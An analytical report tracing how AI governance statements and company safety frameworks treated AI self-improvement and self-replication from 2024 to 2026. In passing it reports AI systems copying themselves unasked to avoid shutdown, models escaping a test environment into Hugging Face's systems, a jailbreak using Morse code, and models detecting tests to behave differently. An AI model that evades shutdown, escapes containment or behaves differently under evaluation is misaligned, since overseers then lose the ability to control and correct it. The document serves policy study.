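
### Does an instructed copy break the rule?

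The copies that AI systems made on instruction in the Fudan trials did not break the version that requires only approval, since the researchers asked for them. They also fall outside the AI Security Institute's definition of self-replication, which is copying without an explicit prompt. The copies probably did break the version that also requires assistance, because the researchers left the systems alone once the trials began. The researchers did supply the machines and software, but they would have done so for any task.

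Under the version about skill, the systems crossed the line even though they were following an instruction. Telling a system to do something doesn't give it the skill to do it. If it did, nobody could test for a forbidden ability, because every test begins with someone asking the system to try.

The title of the December 2024 paper is therefore defensible, at least on the stricter reading of "able to", which the organisers' announcement supports. By that standard, developers crossed the line early. The Fudan group found that some models released in June 2024, three months after the Beijing meeting, may already have had the ability. Anyone could download them, so by the time the researchers ran their tests, no one could recall every copy.

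## 2025: The Singapore Consensus on safety research

The Singapore Consensus lists priorities for technical research on AI safety. It came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed a draft. The contributors treated self-improvement as something to study and measure, and did not set a limit on it, such as the Beijing statement's requirement for human approval and assistance. At least six of them had signed the Beijing statement a year earlier. A second edition, from July 2026, has much more detail on AI systems that do AI research, but it has no self-improvement clause either.

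### Drafting and scope

A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft. Its members included Bengio, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, who had all signed the Beijing statement, and Tegmark, whose institute had produced the Asilomar principles. Both earlier documents contain a clause on self-improvement.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write that the draft of *The Singapore Consensus* drew on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and 33 governments backed. It also drew on existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. The committee sent the draft to every participant and revised it in several rounds, using written and in-person comments. The aim was to bring together "points of broad consensus". Song and colleagues don't describe a vote, so it's hard to tell how many participants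 supported any particular priority. At Asilomar, each principle needed the support of 90% of attendees.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, covers only technical research on making general-purpose AI more trustworthy and excludes policy research. Its three groups of priorities are assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It describes itself as a "living document" open to comments. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority supplied two of its five writing coordinators. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials at the authority describe the consensus as a shared research agenda that governments and developers can use in their own plans.

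Song and colleagues also looked for research that rivals could share with little disadvantage to themselves. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange information about safety. Their examples of what developers could share include risk thresholds and records of serious incidents. Research on self-improvement is harder to share. They warn that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share. A method that gets a model to do better AI research would also help a company speed up its own research.

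### Self-improvement as a research topic

Song and colleagues list AI research and development among the potentially dangerous capabilities to test for, along with psychological manipulation, autonomy and knowledge of weapons. They also list it among the capabilities that could help a system undermine human control, such as evading oversight, acquiring money and computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks. They don't explain why AI research belongs there. Presumably, a system that was good at it could remove its own safeguards or build a successor without any.

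The Singapore Consensus defines loss of control broadly enough to include people passively giving up control as well as AI systems actively resisting human control. A company that automated its research step by step, with someone approving each step, could passively lose control while complying with a rule that required only approval.

Besides capabilities, the Singapore Consensus calls for researchers to measure propensities, meaning how often and why a system uses its abilities against its developers' wishes. This separates ability from conduct, a distinction that the words "able to" in the Beijing clause leave unclear.

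The phrase "recursively self-improving systems" occurs once, in a passage on corrigibility, the property of letting an authorised user shut a system down or change its goals. Song and colleagues ask how far self-improving systems would keep their goals, which they say is hard to predict even in theory. Good's argument has the same gap, since it depends on every successor staying docile. Human approval doesn't solve this problem, because a person can approve a change without knowing how it will affect the system's goals. Keeping the same goals isn't always good either, because a system that kept bad ones through every change would be very hard to correct.

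The Singapore Consensus mentions "technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds" only as future work in testing and proposes none. A technical red line would presumably be a measurable limit, such as a test score. The Beijing wording on improvement has no such limit. The phrase also groups red lines with risk thresholds, although only a red line is a prohibition.

The Singapore Consensus does not mention self-replication, even though the Fudan group had published its first experiments four months earlier. Some of the research it proposes would still help, because better containment could stop a system from copying itself to outside computers, and tools for tracing a model's origin could help people identify unauthorised copies.

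Song and colleagues discuss human approval only in general terms. They write that "humans should ultimately remain in control of general-purpose agents" and suggest that systems making high-stakes decisions may need a person to make the key choices, but they don't apply either point to self-improvement. They also propose research on measuring how far a system is under meaningful human control, which could help define "approval", a word the Beijing clause leaves undefined.

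The Singapore Consensus doubts that people can control every possible system. Its argument is based on Ashby's Law, a principle from the study of control systems that a controller generally needs to be at least as complex as the thing it controls. Human operators have limited speed, expertise and attention, so some systems might be beyond their control even with help from other AI systems. If so, no procedure for approving self-improvement would stay meaningful indefinitely. Ashby's Law is a reason to doubt that people could safely approve a system they can't understand, but they could still refuse to approve it.

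### What the research would do for the Beijing rule

The Beijing signatories wanted three kinds of evidence from developers: tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. According to Song and colleagues, none of these was good enough in 2025. They say tests couldn't rule out a given harmful capability, and cite a system that gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after its release. Quantitative guarantees and proofs couldn't provide strong assurance about how the most advanced systems would behave.

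Probably no developer of an advanced general-purpose model could have met the Beijing burden of proof if a regulator had enforced it in April 2025. A supporter of the Beijing rule might answer that developers who can't show that a system is safe shouldn't build it. But the Beijing signatories had also called for better testing methods, and much of the Singapore Consensus reads like a list of the work needed to make the rule practical.

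Some of that work concerns enforcement. Song and colleagues discuss mechanisms built into computer hardware that could block a job if it failed an authentication check. A government could in principle require a person's authorisation for each large training run, and the chips would not start a run without it, so compliance would not depend on a developer's promise. The check wouldn't stop an agent from rewriting its own tools on computers it already had permission to use. The mechanisms also still needed a lot of engineering.

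Another approach is to build systems that can't improve themselves, which would make approval less important. Song and colleagues argue that the hardest systems to control combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and they propose research on leaving out one of the three. For example, a model with little autonomy could suggest a better training method, but a person would have to try it out. Such a model should satisfy even the strictest reading of the Beijing clause. This approach has a commercial drawback because developers are competing to build more autonomous agents.

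### Who contributed

The document names about 110 people. Eleven worked for large AI companies: four at Google DeepMind, two each at OpenAI and Microsoft, and one each at Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Others came from government bodies in Singapore, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, and from the EU's AI Office. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had signed the Beijing statement.

These people were contributors, though, not signatories, and they took part as individuals. Their participation doesn't mean that OpenAI or Anthropic agreed in Singapore that AI research is a dangerous capability. Employees of the two companies helped produce a document that treats it as potentially dangerous, which is weaker evidence of the companies' views than an agreement would be, but stronger than anything in the Beijing statement.

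Bengio, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang are the six contributors known to have signed the Beijing statement, so ignorance of the Beijing clause can't explain its absence. Nor does its absence mean that the six had changed their minds. A scientist can support a ban in one document and a research programme in another, and Zeng had already criticised the Beijing red lines for lacking a theory to justify them.

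### Two explanations for the missing rule

One explanation is that the organisers dropped the restriction to get broad agreement. A rule against unapproved self-improvement could have interfered with the plans of companies whose employees were contributing, while a proposal to test for AI research ability required much less of them. Experts also disagreed about the danger. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible and others consider it likely. Those who consider it implausible had little reason to support a strict rule.

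The other explanation, which fits the text better, is that such a rule never belonged in a research agenda. If the organisers had left out the self-improvement clause because it was contentious, the less contentious Beijing red lines would probably have survived. It's hard to imagine an AI company publicly defending systems that help people design weapons of mass destruction. But the Singapore Consensus adopts no red lines, on weapons or anything else. There is also no evidence that the consultation draft contained a self-improvement clause, so it may be misleading to say that anyone dropped it.

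I don't think this lets the organisers off entirely.

The kind of document the organisers chose made agreement much easier, because someone who wants to ban self-improving AI and someone who wants to build it can both support research on testing for it. The contributors included people from OpenAI and from ControlAI, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. If the organisers gave anything up to get such broad agreement, they did so when they set the scope, not by weakening a clause later. The document didn't keep strictly to research questions, though. Its sentence about humans remaining in control states a norm, and one more sentence could have applied that norm to self-improvement.

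The International AI Safety Report describes a dilemma in which early safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. The Beijing signatories accepted the risk of acting too early. A research agenda avoids that risk, but it leaves companies free to automate their research while scientists gather evidence.

### The 2026 edition

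The organisers held a second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and published the new edition in July. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) again describe it as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", but they say much more about self-improvement than in the first edition.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| AI research by AI systems | A capability to test for | Also a company practice to measure |
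| Recursive self-improvement | Study whether systems keep their goals | A possible use of companies' internal systems |
| Self-replication | Not covered | An early sign of loss-of-control risk to track |
| Red lines | Develop technical ones | Define usable ones for loss of control and an "intelligence explosion" |
| Human approval | Possible for high-stakes decisions | Detailed guidance for AI agents, but none specific to self-improvement |

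The biggest change concerns how companies use AI internally. Bengio and colleagues report that developers now use their internal models throughout their organisations, including to develop new models and automate safety evaluations. They warn that this might speed up progress beyond what society can manage, and that it already makes it harder for companies to understand whether their own safety oversight works. One research priority is to find out how plausible and how imminent an unmanageable "intelligence explosion" is. Good described the idea in 1965, and it was now a research question for a group that included employees of most of the leading developers.

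Proposed measures for tracking the automation of AI research include how companies divide research work between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, whether automated safety research keeps pace with automated capabilities research, and the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computers, rather than on people. No single measure would be enough. For example, a company that spent $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers would have a capital share of 80%. If computing prices doubled and the company bought the same amount, the share would rise to 89% without any further automation.

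Bengio and colleagues also suggest secure systems for notifying outside authorities when internal uses of AI reach regulatory thresholds. This would give someone outside the company a way to check, which Asilomar principle 22 did not. But the company wouldn't need the authorities' permission to continue.

The new edition cites the Fudan experiments on self-replication led by Xudong Pan, who is also one of the edition's contributors. Bengio and colleagues interpret such results more cautiously than Pan's group did. They see early evidence of individual abilities, including replicating and improving the software around a system's own model, but no evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. A paragraph later, however, they mention "credible fears" that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

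Testing for these abilities has become harder because some models can recognise a test and behave differently. After testing Claude Opus 4.6, the safety organisation Apollo Research concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). A model that hid its skill at AI research could cross a red line based on test scores without being detected. Companies also increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody has verified the overseers. They add that better oversight methods could encourage developers to build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

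The 2025 list of contributors included nobody from a large Chinese technology company, but the 2026 list included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, alongside employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Andrew Yao joined the steering committee, which now included all four conveners of the first IDAIS meeting. Tian Tian of RealAI, another Beijing signatory, also contributed.

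A companion report on AI agents discusses human approval at length. It notes that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is. It cites Singapore's own guidelines, which call for approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies. Training a successor would probably count as a high-stakes decision, although none of these categories mentions it.

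The companion report also has evidence that approval can become a formality. Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both warned the US government about approval fatigue, in which people get used to confirmation prompts and stop reading them. Anthropic's data on agent use is more mixed. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising differently rather than giving up. But interrupting works best when someone can see a mistake as it happens, and a flaw in a newly trained model may not show until much later.

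The companion report's approach lets developers relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable, but the Beijing clause has no such provision. A good record is a weak reason to relax requirements for a self-improving agent, because the record belongs to an earlier version. Research from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the companion report cites, found that agents that improve through experience can become less safe because of what they store in memory. The recommended safeguards include saving earlier versions of an agent's memory so that people can restore them, and monitoring the agent without relying on its own reports.

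This guidance makes it harder to argue that a self-improvement clause would have been out of place in 2026. The clause is more likely absent because the companion report mostly collects practices that companies and governments have already adopted, and there may have been few for self-improvement. Bengio and colleagues leave self-improving agents to future work, describing each one as "a moving target" whose properties keep changing. Oddly, the new edition drops the 2025 passage on whether self-improving systems keep their goals, which is one of the first things anyone approving such a system would need to know.

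## July 2025 to November 2026: Later statements and their wording

Between July 2025 and November 2026, scientists, campaigners and AI company employees published at least eight more statements on advanced AI. The most explicit self-improvement clause among them comes from a gathering of Nobel laureates at the Vatican in July 2026. It opposes fully automated self-improvement unless someone can monitor and halt it. Most of the others ask for something different, such as a ban on superintelligence or tools for slowing AI development later.

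### Red lines without an agreed list

IDAIS held its fourth meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, mainly to discuss AI systems that deceive people. The participants wrote that some existing systems had already shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Earlier IDAIS statements had placed such risks largely in the future, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out. The participants wanted more rigorous testing and monitoring of models by developers and more research on systems that are safe by design. They also called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

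The organisers' summary on the International Dialogues on AI Safety page doesn't mention self-improvement or copying among these red lines. Concordia AI calls the lines "behavioral", which suggests a rule about conduct, whereas the Beijing clause covers what a system can do. On that reading, the Fudan systems that copied themselves unasked to avoid a shutdown crossed a line, but those that copied themselves on instruction didn't. A rule about conduct is harder to check before release, because a system may behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

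IDAIS lists 32 signatories to the Shanghai statement, 12 of whom had signed the Beijing statement. The signatories include Xudong Pan, who led the Fudan experiments, Anthropic's Sam Bowman, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. At the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai the day after the meeting ended, the Chinese engineer Zheng Nanning warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

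Two months later, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a think tank, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but doesn't specify them. The organisers left out the word "extinction" because they expected it to put off most heads of state. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers.

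The organisers suggest some red lines in an FAQ, though they say the campaign endorses none in particular. One would prohibit developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". They attribute this red line to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but it differs from the Beijing clause. It requires human authorisation but not human assistance, so one click could permit a fully automated training cycle. It also doesn't mention new systems, so it might not cover a model that trains a stronger replacement without changing itself.

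The word "significantly" fixes one problem with the Beijing clause by excluding programs that only tune their own settings. But a system that improved by 1% at a time would be twice as good after 70 changes, and a regulator who looked at each change separately might never find a significant one.

Another of the organisers' examples would prohibit systems that people can't immediately shut down after losing meaningful control over them. The idea comes from the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI. It concerns the power to stop a system rather than permission to start one, and several later statements have the same emphasis.

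Unlike the Beijing statement, the call drew signatures from senior people at leading American developers. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, along with Anthropic's Jason Clinton and Google DeepMind's Ian Goodfellow. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed as an organisation, whereas only its chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. But all these signatories endorsed red lines in general, so it's hard to tell how many would accept the one on self-improvement.

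### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These demands don't mention self-improvement. The prohibition would cover superintelligence, the result Good expected from an intelligence explosion, regardless of the process used to develop it.

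This avoids most of the difficulties with the Beijing clause, such as deciding whether reviewing code counts as assistance or whether a compiler improves itself. However, a company could automate all its research and still comply, provided it stopped in time. It would need to know how close it was to superintelligence, and a self-improvement loop would make that harder to judge because the last steps might be the fastest.

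Unlike the earlier clauses, the statement also gives the public a say. Asilomar principle 23 calls for superintelligence to be developed for everyone's benefit but doesn't require consulting the public first. The statement doesn't specify how to measure public support or how many scientists make a consensus.

It has by far the most signatures of any statement here. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 on the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000, and a report from Fudan University counted more than 130,000 by 5 February 2026. The signatories include Bengio and Hinton, five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right.

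### London and the turn to misuse

At the IDAIS meeting in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, participants focused on people who might use AI to attack others. They predicted that within a year, non-state groups "with minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and that biological misuse would soon follow. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the full statement in English and Chinese. The statement has no self-improvement clause. Its closest passage is a remark that AI agents can help build specialised biological models, but the concern there is new pathogens.

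The London Declaration mentions loss of control once, near the end, among the "broader set of risks ahead". Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that all four founders of IDAIS signed it. All four had also signed the Beijing clause. They may have considered cyberattacks more urgent. In both languages they argue for preparing before dangerous capabilities emerge, which is also the best argument for an early rule on self-improvement.

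However, their proposals would do little about self-improvement. They want developers to check users' identities and delay releasing dangerous models, but a company automating its research would be using its own models, with its own staff, before any release.

In the English version of the statement, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Neither set of figures seems to be based on a careful estimate.

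### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026, the participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons known as the Rome Declaration. The text, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), doesn't name them. Its second principle is that "no organisation should initiate, and no government should permit" fully automated recursive self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems".

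Unlike the Asilomar and Beijing clauses, this one specifies who must comply. A company must not start the process, and a government must not allow it. The word "initiate" is also useful because it means the safeguards must exist before the first cycle begins.

The weak point is "fully-automated", because a company that kept one person to approve each training cycle could argue that its process was only partly automated and that the rule didn't apply. The term adds nothing if "recursive self-improvement" has the strict meaning that Anthropic gives it, but under looser definitions it exempts almost everything that companies were doing in 2026.

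Being able to halt a system also doesn't create a duty to halt it. The laureates don't specify when stopping would be "needed" or who would decide. The company could hold the only switch, and might be reluctant to use it while a competitor was catching up. If the system had copied itself elsewhere, the switch might not stop the copies.

The same declaration is stricter about nuclear weapons. It says an automated system should "never" make the final decision to launch one, and the laureates want a treaty to keep people in control. For AI research, they may have settled for monitoring and a way to stop because the work consists of thousands of small decisions, which are harder to reserve for a person than the single decision to launch.

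In a separate principle, they call on governments and companies to "enable coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI, using verification and outside evaluations. It's not clear whether "enable" means making a slowdown possible or starting one.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of the leading AI companies resolved that ambiguity in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter appeared shortly after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

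In their letter, which Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces in full, the employees write that companies "could be close to automating AI research", and that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They don't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". They add that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, which is much the same reason Blue and Hogan had thought the 2023 pause letter hopeless. The employees propose that a government organise the slowdown, if one becomes necessary.

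By the evening of the 28th, the letter had 1,134 signatures, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. Zvi gives a total of 1,224 for the next day, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who signed, later put it at about 1,337.

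These are small fractions of the workforces. Zvi quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. But the signatories are unusually senior, and include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, which no major American developer had done for the Beijing statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had also helped shape the wording.

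The endorsement required little of the companies, since all the duties fall on a government. There may be a good reason for assigning them this way. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, pointed out that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

People with very different aims could accept the wording. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy signed despite being "not in favor of stopping".

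Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter understated the danger. He argued that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean problems like the Hugging Face breach, while some signatories meant human extinction. He also saw little use in "security measures" and "oversight" once recursive self-improvement was properly under way. Zvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and that a blunter letter would have had fewer and less prominent signatories.

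Zvi is probably right about the signatures, but Soares's point about oversight is harder to dismiss. It also applies to the Rome Declaration, since a system far more capable than its operators might stop them from halting it.

### Why an explosion might not happen

In September 2026, a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic and Hinton published a white paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes one of their scenarios, in which a year's progress takes weeks. The group estimates that once AI reaches expert level at research, a single developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. The Beijing clause would probably allow such a workforce if people started all the copies, because the systems wouldn't be copying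 themselves.

The white paper also gives several reasons why an explosion might not happen:

- **Limited computing power.** Millions of AI researchers would need chips to think with and more chips for their experiments.
- **Work that resists automation.** If people still had to do a tenth of the research at their usual speed, the whole process could never become more than ten times faster, however quick the AI systems were.
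- **Diminishing returns.** Each further gain in capability might bring less benefit than the last, much as Thorstad argues.
- **Slow training runs.** A new model takes time to train, even if its designers think very fast.

The last of these alters Yudkowsky's toy calculation considerably. Suppose each doubling also requires a three-month training run that never gets shorter, perhaps because models grow as fast as computers do. Then *n* doublings take 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + *n*/4 years. Ten doublings take about six and a half years instead of four, and progress settles at roughly one doubling every three months. That is sixteenfold growth a year, which would be very hard for a government to keep up with, but it never becomes infinite.

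The objections make the most extreme scenario less likely, but the milder ones are still not safe. The authors want governments to prepare with mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators, safety requirements for testing powerful systems, and ways to pause certain AI work. Olson quotes their warning that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

### The statement against Anthropic

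*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could "escape human control" while racing "to build it first", and of weakening its safety pledges. It ends with a call to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". It doesn't propose any rule on self-improvement.

The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a different ending of the statement in one passage, probably from an earlier draft, about curbing Anthropic's "political influence" and rejecting its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, signed the statement but went further, calling on Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for laws requiring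 its competitors to stop too.

The statement had 92 names on the first day. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 by the following evening. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, says the Center for AI Safety organised the statement, but the center's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the center "joined" the coalition. The signatories included three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Soares.

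Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, also signed. Constantin quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". That may explain why the signed statement contains no rule. Someone who wants faster AI can object to Anthropic's power, but would presumably refuse to sign a general limit on self-improvement.

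### How the wording changed

The table leaves out the London statement and the statement against Anthropic, because neither proposes a limit on AI development that would cover self-improvement.

| Statement | Which act? | Conduct or ability? | Who carries the duty? | What makes it permissible? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Actions AI must never take; the organisers' summary lists none | Conduct | Developers, for safety testing | No exceptions in the summary | An international body would coordinate verification |
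| Global Call, September 2025 (example only) | Replication or significant self-improvement | Ability | Implicitly, developers and deployers | Explicit human authorisation | Possibly an international inspectorate |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence by any method | Ability of the finished system | Implicitly, developers | Scientific consensus and public support | Unspecified |
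| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Fully automated recursive self-improvement | Conduct of organisations | Organisations and governments | Means to monitor and halt it | Governments, implicitly |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Automated AI development | Pace of the whole field | US government, to support building tools | No restriction yet | Tools still to be developed |
| White paper, September 2026 | Automated AI research | Conduct of developers | Governments and developers | Safety requirements, with ways to pause | Independent evaluators |

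The Asilomar and Beijing clauses are about "AI systems", while the Rome Declaration is about organisations and the employees' letter about the whole frontier of AI development. The later wording fits how companies were working by 2026, when self-improvement meant a large operation with many agents and people rather than one program editing its own code. It also answers the objection from Gebru and her colleagues that such documents distract from the companies responsible.

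Copying disappeared almost completely from the proposals, and only the Global Call's example still mentions it. This leaves a gap, because rules for organisations work badly when someone downloads a model and it spreads between computers. By then, there may be no organisation running the process. Copying was also the part of the Beijing clause that researchers found easiest to test.

The requirement also changed from approval to the ability to stop. The Beijing clause bars a system from improving itself until a person agrees. The Rome Declaration lets an organisation start once it can monitor and halt the process, which then continues unless someone intervenes. This is more practical because nobody has to read 200 changes a day. A regulator could also order a drill to test the switch, whereas it's difficult to test whether an approver has understood a proposal.

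But someone has to notice the problem in time. If a year's worth of progress took four weeks, research would be running about 13 times as fast as before, and a safety committee that met once a month would have more than a year's worth of changes to consider at each meeting.

The Superintelligence Statement came halfway through the period and is stricter than any statement from 2024, so the shift from prohibition to pacing was not steady. The call for a ban came from campaigners and the public, while most of those who called for pacing in July 2026 worked for the companies that would have to slow their development.

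The two demands are compatible, since nobody could enforce a ban without tools to detect and stop forbidden work. Pacing is also easier to defend while experts disagree about whether an explosion will happen, because unused tools would do much less harm than an unnecessary ban. But the employees' letter doesn't specify when anyone should use the tools. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), American state lawmakers called on the companies to immediately set up a pacing agreement among themselves.

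### Repeat signatories and refusals

| Person | Statements signed, or co-written in the case of the white paper (incomplete) |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Asilomar, Ditchley, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai, Global Call, Superintelligence Statement, London |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai, Global Call, Superintelligence Statement, white paper |
| Dawn Song | Ditchley, Beijing, Global Call, Pacing the Frontier |
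| Max Tegmark | Ditchley, Shanghai, Global Call, statement against Anthropic |
| Jakub Pachocki | Global Call, Pacing the Frontier, white paper |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Asilomar, Global Call, statement against Anthropic |

The statements Song signed vary the most in wording. She endorsed the Beijing clause as a professor at Berkeley and the much milder request for pacing tools as a vice president at Meta. This doesn't show that she had changed her mind, since the employees' letter was the one available to people in her position.

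Only one of the 24 Beijing signatories, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, was among the first 92 to sign the statement against Anthropic. Bengio, Hinton and Russell were not among the 92, perhaps because they disagreed with singling out one company or had not seen the statement in time.

Refusals are much harder to document than signatures because most people who don't sign never explain why. Hibbard did publish his reasons for not signing the Asilomar principles. Zvi described xAI, by then part of SpaceX, as "conspicuously missing" from the employees' letter. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had signed the Asilomar principles in 2017.

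## How AI developers responded, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds and promised stronger safeguards once a model reached them, rather than adopting the Beijing rule that an AI system may improve itself only with human approval and assistance. Each company judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, and can usually continue development if it has. By November 2026, Anthropic was warning that its future models might soon reach its threshold for automated research, and OpenAI had set a date for building an automated researcher.

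### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. Each company promised to define thresholds at which its models' risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

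Under that last promise, a company could still let its AI systems design their successors, because each company chose its own thresholds and the commitments didn't require a threshold for self-improvement.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Neither Zhipu nor any other Chinese developer was among them. The closest Chinese equivalent is a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It covers both self-replication and automated AI research, but the laboratory is a research institute, and the framework doesn't bind any company.

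### From copying to research

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, so neither began as a reply to the Beijing statement. Both frameworks covered self-copying from the start. Anthropic's set a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation" that would have triggered stricter safeguards. OpenAI's had a category called model autonomy, which included a system's ability to survive and copy itself outside the company's control. Google DeepMind's first framework came out on 17 May 2024, and AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists autonomy among its domains. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

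All three companies later gave self-replication less weight. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold for self-replication with a "checkpoint", which prompts further tests but no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically. The company had concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, didn't justify stricter safeguards. Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy domain from the second version of its framework in February 2025. Two months later OpenAI put self-replication in a new group of "research" categories, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. OpenAI studies these risks without tying them to fixed safeguards.

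The Fudan group published its first self-replication experiments in December 2024, so evidence that AI systems could copy themselves was growing while the companies were relaxing their rules on it. The companies may have had a good reason, since a commercial model, unlike the ones in those experiments, would first have to steal its own weights. Still, on the stricter reading of the Beijing clause, the ability to self-replicate is already a violation.

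Automated AI research and development became more important over the same period. Anthropic added a threshold for it in October 2024, saying that AI progress might become too fast and unpredictable for the company to evaluate the risks.

### Anthropic's threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

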